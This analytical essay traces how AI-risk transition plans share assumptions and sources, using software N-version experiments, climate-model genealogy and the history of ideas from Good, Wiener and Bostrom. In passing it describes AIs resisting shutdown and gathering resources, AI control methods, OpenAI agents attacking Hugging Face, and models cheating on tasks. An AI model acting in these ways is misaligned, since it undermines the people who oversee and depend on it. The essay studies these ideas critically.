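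The strongest part of the reply is that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but had never tested whether failures were independent. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports that a NASA-led team ran such a test on 20 other programs and also rejected independence. The team included both Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics, so this was not an outside replication, but neither was it the work of Knight's allies alone. Nobody had compared two processes on the same problem, so it was still unknown whether a stricter process would reduce the correlation. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for their program, and they allowed that using more versions might still achieve the required reliability.

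Because of its cost, N-version programming was used mostly in safety-critical systems. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes a revival of the technique now that language models can write extra versions cheaply. Versions written by one model all draw on the same training, so there is less reason to expect them to be independent than there is for versions written by 27 students.

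### How many climate models there are

Climate scientists face the same problem, though nobody tries to keep their teams apart. Modelling centres around the world submit simulations to the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has often reported the plain average of the models. Averaging cancels errors that differ from model to model but leaves those the models share.

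Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, asked how much separate information 24 models from CMIP's third round (CMIP3) contained. For 35 quantities, such as rainfall, cloud cover and wind, they mapped how far each model's simulation of 1979–1999 differed from observations. The models' error maps looked alike. For winter rainfall, even the least typical model's errors had a correlation of 0.52 with the average error of all the models, and the most typical model's errors had a correlation of 0.81.

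They then removed from each map the part that it shared with the average error, and counted how many different patterns remained. One of their two methods uses the eigenvalues λ of the table of correlations between the models:

effective number = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If the 24 error maps are unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and the formula gives 24. If they are identical, one eigenvalue is 24, the rest are zero, and the formula gives 1. For the real models, the eigenvalue method gave 7.5 and the other method gave 9. When Pennell and Reichler left in the error common to the models, the eigenvalue method gave only three or four. This lower figure matters more for judging whether the models' average is wrong, because averaging cannot cancel the common error.

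Even three or four effectively independent models may be too high an estimate. For 24 models that all correlate at 0.4, the eigenvalue method gives about 5, while the formula for the precision of an average gives 2.4. The eigenvalue method counts varieties of error rather than measuring the accuracy of the mean, so it squares the correlations, which makes them smaller.

Shared institutions and code explained surprisingly little of the similarity between the models' errors. Nine pairs of models with clearly similar errors came from the same centre or shared code. But when Pennell and Reichler dropped six models from the most similar of these pairs, the effective number of models rose by less than 10%. They concluded that the similarities extend across all the models, probably because modellers work at similar resolutions and use similar numerical methods and approximations. Adding a 25th model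 would have added 1% to 1.5% more information, compared with about 4% if the models were independent.

### Family trees and weights

Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, measured how similar climate models' simulated patterns of temperature or rainfall were, and grouped the closest models step by step into a tree. The tree matched the models' known history. Models from one institution clustered together, as did models with versions of the same atmospheric component and successive versions of a single model. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, extended the work to the next generation. The new models matched observations better, but most were still close to their predecessors, and some modelling groups had exchanged ideas and code.

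Models could in principle produce similar output because they are all correct, so a record of which models took code from which others is stronger evidence of descent. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, compiled such a record from the published literature. They traced 167 models to 12 main families and found that models in the same family often behave alike. One family, named after a US model of the 1980s, supplied 3 runs to CMIP3, 17 to CMIP5 and 32 to CMIP6, according to a 2022 supplement by Kuma and colleagues. A plain average counts each of those runs separately. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024) notes that weighting by family lowers the models' average climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide.

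An older habit was to keep one simulation per modelling centre, but as Annan and Hargreaves (2017) point out, it is unclear where to draw the line when centres share components. A scheme called Climate model Weighting by Independence and Performance (ClimWIP) avoids drawing a line. It gives model i a weight proportional to

exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²))

where Dᵢ is the model's distance from observations, Sᵢⱼ is its distance from another model j, the sum runs over all the other models, and the two σ terms set how quickly the weights fall with distance. If two models are identical and far from the rest, each denominator is 2, so the pair gets one vote between them.

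Researchers still have to choose the σ terms. *A network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity* (2024) sets σ_D by treating each model in turn as the truth and checking whether the weighted projections of the others usually include its projection. This test guards against overconfidence when models differ, but it can't detect a mistake that every model makes.

Other methods weight independence differently or leave it out. *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread* (Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues, 2022) chooses a subset of models. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) weights models by how well they predict observations withheld from the fitting. After some twenty years of such work, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) still describes combining models into one projection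 as an unresolved problem. It discusses the alternative of keeping several credible models and choosing policy knowing that any of them may be correct.

### When agreement between models confirms a result

Philosophers and biologists had argued about this before climate models became prominent. The population biologist Richard Levins wrote in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He argued that every model simplifies, so scientists should study a problem with several models that simplify in different ways. If the models give the same result, it probably does not depend on any one simplification.

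William Wimsatt extended the idea to measurement and perception in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), and described how it goes wrong. Many mathematical models had agreed that natural selection between groups of organisms, as opposed to individuals, must be weak. But the models agreed because they shared assumptions that favoured this answer. One was that migrants from all groups mix in a single pool before founding new groups, which erases most of the differences between groups that selection could act on. Laboratory experiments on flour beetles had produced strong group selection.

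Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized the general argument in 1993. If we know that one of the models is true, a result that all of them imply must be true. But if all the models are false, or if we can't tell, Orzack and Sober saw no reason why the shared result should be true, since it may follow from a false assumption the models share. Levins replied that the shared part of the models should have its own support, and that varying the rest shows whether the result depends on that part. This answers much of the objection, but it requires evidence for the shared part, however many models agree.

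The philosopher Wendy Parker applied similar tests to climate models in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011). In her view, agreement supports a prediction if at least one model in the set is probably right about it, or if the models would be less likely to agree if the prediction were false. She did not think scientists could show that the ensembles of the time met these conditions. Elisabeth Lloyd was more favourable to agreement as evidence in *Model Robustness as a Confirmatory Virtue* (2015). She argued that climate models share a causal core, the warming effect of greenhouse gases, and that varied observations support the assumptions of the individual models as well as their results. She considered a shared core a strength when there is separate evidence for it.

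On either view, agreement among the transition plans is weaker evidence than agreement among climate models. Climate models calculate warming from physical assumptions, so they at least agree on a result. Many of the plans assume the speed claim or the control claim and go on to policy. Ten policies that all assume an intelligence explosion don't test whether one will happen. Plans whose authors argue for a premise on separate grounds, such as incidents inside a company or a model of research speed, are better evidence for it than plans that simply adopt it.

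### From programs and models to plans

The 27 students show that authors can make the same mistakes without having met. Plan authors with no connection to one another may likewise misjudge a hard question in the same way, particularly a question about systems that nobody has built. Review by colleagues is an imperfect safeguard because, like software testing, it probably catches individual slips more easily than misconceptions that the reviewers share.

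The climate studies suggest how to study the sources of shared error that researchers can trace. Masson and Knutti compared models' outputs, and Kuma and colleagues traced their code. For plans, the equivalent is to compare premises and trace the texts, people and data they came from. Merging plans from the same employer could still leave most of the dependence in place, since Pennell and Reichler found that discarding models from the same centre hardly raised their estimate of the effective number of models.

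Correlated errors in plans for superintelligent AI can't be measured as they were in software and climate models. Knight and Leveson had a million test cases and a trusted program to check the results against, and climate scientists have decades of observations. A premise about superintelligence will prove true or false only once. Measurement is also limited for life-critical software. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that software versions fail independently at the extreme reliability such systems need. Any figure for the correlation between plans is therefore a judgment, and whoever gives it should defend it separately for each channel of shared error.

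The students also had no reason to make their programs agree. People who write plans want governments and companies to act on them, and officials are easier to persuade if they already accept the premises. Plans may therefore agree partly because they are written for the same audience, a source of dependence absent from both the software experiment and the climate models.

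## The books and papers the plans descend from

Researchers could trace shared code between climate models because modelling groups publish what they borrow, but people who write transition plans often don't say where they got their ideas. Many of these ideas are older than the AI systems the plans are about. The statistician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought together most of the related concepts in *Superintelligence* (2014), which was also read in China.

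When only handwritten copies of a lost text survive, scholars trace how the copies are related by comparing their mistakes. A correct word shared by two copies is weak evidence that they are related, because both scribes may have worked from a good text. If both copies skip the same line, one scribe probably copied the other, or both copied a third who had skipped it. The method can mislead when a mistake is easy to make independently, like the faults that Knight and Leveson's programmers produced without any contact. A shared peculiarity is therefore good evidence of common descent only if people would be unlikely to arrive at it separately.

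One example is a story in the AI safety literature about a neural network that the US Army supposedly trained to spot camouflaged tanks, but which learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, used the story in a 2008 essay but noted that he could find no first-hand report of it. Anyone who tells it as fact has almost certainly taken it from someone else. The belief that advanced AI will be hard to control is different, because a person could form it by working with AI.

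If a plan explicitly cites a book or paper, it descends from that work. A distinctive term shows that the plan's author has encountered the idea, though perhaps at third hand and with a changed meaning. A similarity between two arguments is much weaker evidence, because both authors may have reached the same point independently.

### Wiener, Good and the people who quote them

In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control eventually, and he pointed to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which imagines machines evolving as living things do. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) also named Butler in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, but he based his warning on existing programs, including a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of training, could beat the man who had programmed it. He warned that machines act faster than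 people can understand them, so a person may learn too late that he should have switched one off. He also warned that a machine pursues the purpose people put into it, which may only imitate what they want. He imagined a bottle factory that maximises output until its unsold stock bankrupts the owner, and a military machine that wins on points at the cost of national survival.

Wiener did not predict an intelligence explosion. He thought that for a long time there would be some level at which the brain was better than the machine. Good (1966) supplied the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most writers date to 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought the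 explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But his argument works only if the design of better machines is held back by a shortage of intelligence rather than of chips, experiments or money.

Good was also more hopeful than the later writers he is grouped with. His paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the novelist Vernor Vinge all start their quotations later, at the definition of ultraintelligence. That is a natural place to start, so they needn't have copied one another, but leaving out the opening makes Good look more like an early alarmist than he was. He did add the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The quotation collection at organism.earth drops the condition without marking the cut, and Gizmodo replaces it with an ellipsis. Judging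 by his opening sentence, Good had more in common with Aschenbrenner, who wants America to build superintelligence soon, than with MIRI.

A copying error in Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) gives a small clue to who read whom. Its quotation from Good contains a doubled word, "any any man". Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) has "any man" and cites Good's paper, so Yudkowsky probably quoted it directly, although he could have corrected so obvious an error.

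### What Bostrom assembled

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that nearly all goal-seeking systems would protect themselves, resist changes to their goals and gather resources without being told to, unless their designers prevented it. A chess-playing robot, for example, would resist being switched off because it can't win games when it is off. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay made the related point that an AI could destroy people without hating them, because it may have another use for their atoms.

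Omohundro and Yudkowsky knew of each other's work, so their texts may not be independent sources. In a talk at Stanford in October 2007, Omohundro pointed out Yudkowsky in the audience and described the aims of Yudkowsky's institute. A transcript appears in the comments on KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Omohundro's remedy in that talk was a large population of AIs and humans under a common constitution, with AIs policing other AIs, a very different arrangement from the single dominant AI that Yudkowsky and Bostrom worried about.

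Bostrom developed Omohundro's drives into the idea of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as survival and resources, because these help with almost any final goal. His orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, so a highly intelligent system need not be kind. The thesis does not imply that bad goals are likely.

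A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. A government, a company or an AI system could hold one. The lead is relative to current rivals. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now.

Bostrom also divided the ways of keeping AI safe into two kinds. Capability control limits what a system can do, for instance by isolating it or keeping it weak. Motivation selection shapes what the system wants, so that it has no wish to do harm. He expected capability control to work only for a while, since a superintelligence would eventually get around it.

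Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already written a mathematical model of racing, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus s wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams.

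Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ. The trailing team can win only by cutting its own safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's. It gains by doing this if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. This simplifies to s > Δ/e, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut is Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. If the teams regard losing to each other as no better than a disaster, e is 1 and the figure rises to 80%.

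Aschenbrenner can cite the formula to argue for a larger lead, which raises Δ, and the AI Futures Project can cite it to argue for a deal with China, which lowers e. Two authors who take the racing model from the same paper may share any mistake in it, even though their opposite recommendations make them look independent.

Brundage (2015), reviewing *Superintelligence*, judged it clearer and more rigorous than earlier books on the subject. A reading group on the book followed a schedule that MIRI had drawn up (*Superintelligence 8*), so people who would later disagree about AI policy were learning the same definitions from the same chapters.

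### Tracing the concepts into the plans

The clearest line of descent is from Yudkowsky's writing to MIRI's proposed treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which announced the treaty, refers readers to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the danger that AI systems will have the wrong goals. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) nearly repeats the book's title in its opening words, "If anyone, anywhere builds a superhuman artificial intelligence using present methods". The treaty and the book are therefore one source for the control claim.

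Decisive strategic advantage is harder to trace. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale observes that much AI policy work assumes the concept without naming it, and attributes this largely to the influence of *Situational Awareness*. Hendrycks and colleagues write of weapons that give "a decisive advantage over rivals", and call the extreme case, in which one state has complete control and its rivals are at its mercy, a "strategic monopoly". This is almost exactly Bostrom's idea, but the precedents they use come from nuclear history, such as Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union. American hawks worried about a brief monopoly on a decisive weapon in the late 1940s, independently of AI theory, so the passage probably draws on both Bostrom and nuclear strategy.

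The same passage compares a state that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Members of the reading group had used that example in 2014, and others had objected that disease and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of the conquest. Some years later Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to lead *AI 2027*, defended the example in the same thread, arguing that an AI could recruit human factions too. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions neither the disease nor the allies. This may not be a copied error, since popular histories of the conquest make the same omission and anyone looking for a lopsided war might think of Cortés.

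A ratio is a better candidate for copying. Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that automated research could compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. Nine months later, Hendrycks and colleagues used nearly the same ratio in their illustration. The shared units make copying more plausible, as does the fact that *Situational Awareness* was by then the best-known plan in Washington, though two people could both pick a round number like ten.

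Counting shared words would wrongly link some writers to Bostrom because they use "decisive" in its everyday sense. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit "decisive action" by two governments with delaying superintelligence, meaning only that the governments acted firmly. Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's treaty, uses the word the same way when he calls for a "decisive halt".

Bostrom's concept of a decisive strategic advantage is nonetheless present in Plan A, whose inspection system exists largely to stop a hidden project from gaining an unbeatable lead. The link is Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A and wrote a 2019 essay titled *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. A more telling sign of Plan A's origins is its use of the term "acausal trade", which one reader complained that politicians neither know nor care about. The term refers to cooperation between agents who never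 communicate but can predict each other's reasoning. It comes from online discussions of decision theory among Yudkowsky's readers, and a defence analyst would be unlikely to arrive at it independently.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could gain a decisive advantage and subdue other states. MIRI, by contrast, thinks that building superintelligence with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe whoever does it, so no government would benefit from the lead. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, at least state as an assumption that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and argue that racing for it would then invite a great-power war. Hendrycks and colleagues reached a similar conclusion three months later. This is little evidence of copying, because anyone who grants the premise and knows the history of deterrence could make the same argument.

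Capability control and motivation selection also have counterparts in the plans. Plan A's guarded data centres are a form of capability control, and its pause allows time for motivation selection. Google DeepMind's paper pairs training meant to produce well-behaved models with monitoring meant to limit the damage if a model misbehaves anyway. OpenAI's proposed limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people is a form of keeping the system weak. These ideas need not have come from Bostrom, since banks also try to hire honest clerks and still lock the vault.

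### The assumptions that have aged

The literature up to 2014 describes a kind of AI quite unlike the systems built later. Yudkowsky and others of his generation doubted that neural networks would lead to advanced AI and expected something closer to a chess engine that reasons by explicit rules. Such a program needs no long training run, so it might rewrite itself and go from human level to far beyond within hours or weeks. Pimpale argues that language models would take months to years to make the same jump, because each improvement requires training. Several projects could then advance at once, with no single one far ahead.

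Critics had attacked the idea of a very fast takeoff before language models arrived. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an exchange that began in 2008. In it, the economist Robin Hanson argued that improvements would come from many places and spread between firms, as in the rest of the economy. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar point in the 2014 reading group. He pointed out that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed with Bostrom that a very rapid and surprising jump could bring a decisive advantage, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such a jump.

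Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) made the disagreement measurable. He called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than any year on record, so even a slow takeoff would be an upheaval. His main argument was that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at research, someone will build a slightly worse one, and people will use it. The most advanced system would therefore appear in a world that earlier systems had already transformed.

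The labels for takeoff speed have since caused confusion. Bostrom called a takeoff lasting minutes to days fast and one lasting months or years moderate, but Pimpale calls months to years slow. Two plans can therefore disagree about whether takeoff will be "fast" while expecting the same thing to happen.

Kokotajlo's 2019 essay replied to the gradual view by arguing that a lead of fixed length in time becomes a larger lead in technology as progress speeds up. If research runs ten times faster, a one-year lead equals ten years of progress at the old pace. A leader could therefore still gain a decisive advantage without a very fast takeoff, but only if rivals fail to steal or copy its work during that year.

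Several plans have since adopted part of Christiano's view. DeepMind's paper assumes that capabilities will grow roughly continuously with the resources that go into them, and OpenAI's successive thresholds would be useless if a system could pass them all in an afternoon. Hendrycks and colleagues keep the idea of one state with a monopoly, but they can't be relying on a takeoff of hours, because deterrence by sabotage works only if rivals have time to notice a project and attack it. Kokotajlo's own team now writes about rival companies and two governments over several years. Aschenbrenner's plan stays closest to the older picture, with one national project in front.

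Training on human text has made the older argument about motives harder to sustain. In Bostrom's book, much of the difficulty lies in getting human values into a machine that starts without them. Language models learn a great deal about human values from what people have written, though a model can know what people want without wanting it. Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that models take on a wide range of human-like motives in training, and he rejected the claim that they must come to seek power. MIRI, by contrast, has kept its conclusion but now argues for it largely from the fact that developers train systems they don't understand. MIRI's history alone doesn't show whether the conclusion is well supported or whether MIRI looked for a new argument to keep it.

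MIRI changed its mind about hardware. Before 2013, while it was still called the Singularity Institute, it suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight". If that had been right, capping the compute used in training would do little, yet MIRI's treaty now relies on such caps. MIRI therefore did not inherit the compute claim from its own early writing, though one member of the reading group did suggest in passing in 2014 that an international agreement might confine advanced AI to a limited amount of hardware for a time.

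### Does the origin matter?

Whether a claim is true doesn't depend on whether its holders learned it from a book. Good's argument would be just as strong or weak if someone else had thought of it, and some predictions in this literature have begun to look better. Omohundro warned that a system built for a harmless purpose might break into other machines unless its designers prevented it. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is some evidence for his view, regardless of who had read his paper, but it is limited because the agents' test was about breaking into computers.

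An endorsement's origin affects how much it adds, as it did with Goldman's guru and his followers. An author who looks for the premise missing from Good's argument, and measures how far chips or experiments limit research, adds far more than one who repeats the argument. By that standard, Hanson and Christiano strengthened the speed claim, because their criticism removed its least defensible part, the takeoff in days. The remaining claim has at least met informed opposition from people who had read the same books.

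A stronger objection is that Wiener and Good reached their views decades before MIRI or any forum of Yudkowsky's readers existed. One of those readers found Wiener's essay and remarked on how closely it matched the community's own themes, which suggests that the community had not taken them from him. Wiener should therefore count as a separate source, but only for the claim about control, because he did not predict an intelligence explosion. Good is a separate source for the claim about speed, but a doubtful one for the claim about danger. Neither wrote about chips as a means of control or about a contest between America and China over AI.

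Turing, Wiener and Good also shared a tradition. Turing and Wiener both invoked Butler, and Good had been the chief statistician on Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Victor Zhenyi Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) traces the concern with extinction to early cybernetics, Wiener's field, and to transhumanism, the movement to enhance humans through technology. It contrasts this concern with an older meaning of safety, in which engineers keep the ordinary risks of a product within acceptable limits.

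Later writers also chose these predecessors with hindsight. Wiener complained in 1960 that many people had "pooh-poohed" the dangers of machines, and hardly anyone quotes those people now. If a hundred scientists of that period had opinions about intelligent machines and later writers cite only the three who were worried, then the agreement between those three and today's plans is partly a result of that selection. Wiener's argument about purposes still deserves weight, because a reader can check it against the behaviour of real machines, as he did with the checkers program.

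## Shared employers, co-authors and careers

Colleagues can pass on an assumption without citing anyone, by talking in meetings, commenting on one another's drafts and carrying habits of thought from one employer to the next. Author lists and career histories show who had the chance to do this, but not what anyone said. They also don't show whether colleagues came to share a belief by working together, because people who already share a belief tend to seek out the same employers.

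### Ties between the plans

Plan A's six authors are Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland, Dean, Greenblatt and Halstead. Axios' *First look* identifies Kokotajlo as a former OpenAI researcher and Thomas Larsen as a co-author of *AI 2027*. Before Plan A, Ryan Greenblatt co-wrote a 2024 paper on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its safeguards. Plan A's guarded data centres apply a similar idea on a national scale.

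Paul Christiano, who criticised the idea of a very fast takeoff, wrote none of the nine plans but has professional ties to several of their authors. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, he worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, began as a project. He now heads safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei. He and Bengio later sat on the expert panel that commented on the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit.

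One paper accounts for most of the direct ties. In September 2026, Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues (2026) published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which urged governments to prepare for a possible intelligence explosion. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio and Dawn Song, who had all worked on Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the first version of the scientists' plan. They also include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

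The table lists ties that author lists, official acknowledgements or named articles document.

| People | Tie | Plans it connects | Date of tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and OpenAI | Employment | AI Futures Project; OpenAI | Before *AI 2027* |
| Hinton, Bengio, Song, Pachocki and Clark | Joint paper | *Managing Extreme AI Risks*; OpenAI; Amodei | September 2026 |
| Song and Alexandr Wang | Both work at Meta | *Managing Extreme AI Risks*; *Superintelligence Strategy* | After both plans |
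| Amodei and Christiano, who also worked at OpenAI | Joint paper; employment | Amodei; OpenAI | 2016 for the paper |
| Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika; Mazeika and Bengio, Hinton and Song | Joint papers | *Superintelligence Strategy*; *Managing Extreme AI Risks* | 2024 and January 2025 |
| Bengio and Christiano | Advisory panel | *Managing Extreme AI Risks*; Amodei, through Christiano | 2023 |

The nine plans make 36 pairs. Two plans are one step apart if people behind them (the authors, or the founders and chief scientists of the organisation that published the plan) have worked for the same organisation or written a paper together. Five pairs are one step apart. The AI Futures Project, Amodei and *Managing Extreme AI Risks* each connect to OpenAI, and *Managing Extreme AI Risks* also connects to Amodei and *Superintelligence Strategy*. Another four pairs are two steps apart, meaning they connect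 through a third plan. The table shows no ties for Aschenbrenner, *A Narrow Path*, Google DeepMind or MIRI.

These counts are minimums because they include only ties found in the kinds of document in the table. From general knowledge, Aschenbrenner and Amodei worked at OpenAI, Larsen did research at MIRI, and Hendrycks did his doctorate at Berkeley with Song as an adviser. Adding these ties would put ten pairs one step apart and seven more two steps apart. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who sat on OpenAI's board and later joined Anthropic, would add another link to the several that already exist between those two companies.

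Two-step ties are weak evidence of influence. Mazeika is connected to Bengio through the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which lists more than 90 names, making more than 4,000 pairs of co-authors. Many of those pairs may never have spoken. The list also includes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject the speed claim.

A tie can also explain what a plan contains only if it came before the plan. Song and Wang became colleagues at Meta after their plans appeared. The September paper came more than two years after *Managing Extreme AI Risks*, so it can't explain that plan's premises, but it could have influenced the proposal OpenAI published two months later. Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI came before his plans.

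### Twenty-two signatures on one paper

Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that the September paper's authors signed in a personal capacity. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published the paper. Besides the five people in the table, its authors include Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer; the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves; and the economist Anton Korinek.

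They start from the familiar feedback loop, in which AI systems help build better ones, and estimate how large it could become. Only thousands of researchers work on frontier AI today. Once AI reaches expert level, one leading developer's existing compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

Whether this loop speeds up depends on a figure called returns to research effort, which Sina's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026) explains. Below 1, each round of improvement adds less than the one before. Above 1, each round adds enough research capacity to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The forecast relies on historical estimates that put the figure above 1. If that continued after AI had taken over all the research, and if compute and data created no new bottleneck, progress could become ten times faster in about a year and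 a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that the authors consider an explosion far from certain and list several things that could slow one, including compute shortages and tasks that are hard to automate. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, in *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), they add that training a large model takes three months or more and that models still disobey instructions and cheat on tasks. They think the explosion has not begun but that the newest systems are probably approaching the turning point.

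The paper therefore makes the speed claim conditionally. It makes the control claim by warning that people may have little or no oversight of automated research, which raises the risk that superintelligent systems permanently escape control. It also draws on the compute claim by proposing that governments arrange with data centres to pause particular research projects. The published summary names neither the United States nor China, though it calls for international agreements and for clarity about how deterrence would work.

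The twenty-two people who endorsed the text all agree with its argument because anyone who rejected it would not have signed. Yann LeCun took no part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. The signatures alone don't show how many people the organisers asked or how many refused.

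Eighteen months earlier, Forethought's report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had already argued that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. Some of the 22 may have worked this out for themselves, but others were probably judging someone else's argument. By Goldman's reasoning, their endorsements add evidence only to the extent that they would have rejected a bad argument.

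Several signatories did contribute something of their own. Pachocki and Clark can see how much research AI does inside OpenAI and Anthropic, which outsiders can't. Korinek co-wrote *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, which models an economy with two reinforcing loops. Research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. The model gives a mathematical condition for growth to become explosive. Horvitz had reason to be cautious, having co-written a 2012 report on an expert panel that thought people dwelt too much on radical long-term outcomes of AI. The panel was especially critical of the idea of a technological singularity, which is closely related to the intelligence explosion. His signature suggests that he changed his mind, which makes it stronger evidence than the signature of someone who had always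 held his current view.

Under the effective-number formula, the 22 authors would count as roughly three independent sources if their errors had a correlation of 0.3, and roughly four if it were 0.2. Nobody has measured the correlation, but three or four is a reasonable figure for people who all endorse one argument but include insiders from two rival companies, an economist with his own model and a former sceptic. The authors signed in a personal capacity, so OpenAI and Anthropic haven't endorsed the paper as companies, but this doesn't change the estimate much because Pachocki and Clark still got their evidence at work.

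Adding the paper to the plans as a tenth source would also be a mistake. Pachocki wrote the essay behind OpenAI's November post, and both the September paper and the post propose limits on how fast capabilities may grow. The paper also proposes auditors inside companies, who resemble the outside evaluators that Amodei, Clark's co-founder, had proposed two weeks earlier. Counting the paper, OpenAI's post and Amodei's essays separately would count some of the same people's views twice.

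Dong Jing, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, relays Hinton's remark of 3 October 2026 that many frontier researchers only recently came to believe an intelligence explosion could happen soon. Their agreement deserves more weight if they changed their minds because each had seen better systems at work than if most of them were reacting to the same few figures that Anthropic and OpenAI had published.

Employers may matter too. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that those at frontier companies and those in universities were divided over explosive growth. Company researchers may know more about current systems, or they may absorb their colleagues' expectations. People who expect explosive growth may also be more likely to take jobs at the companies trying to bring it about. These explanations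 can't be separated by interviewing people once, and 25 people are too few to measure the size of the gap.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across a much larger group than the people who wrote the plans. Their paper, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, compares AI safety, which they associate with controlling advanced systems, with AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as bias. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 216 keywords, and used a language model to remove irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

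They used the keywords in each author's papers to label the author as purely safety, purely ethics or mixed. They then linked authors who had written together, keeping only the 4,564 with at least two papers. Their main measure was homophily, the share of links that join people with the same label. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Shuffling the labels at random, or rewiring the links while keeping each author's number of links, produced significantly lower figures.

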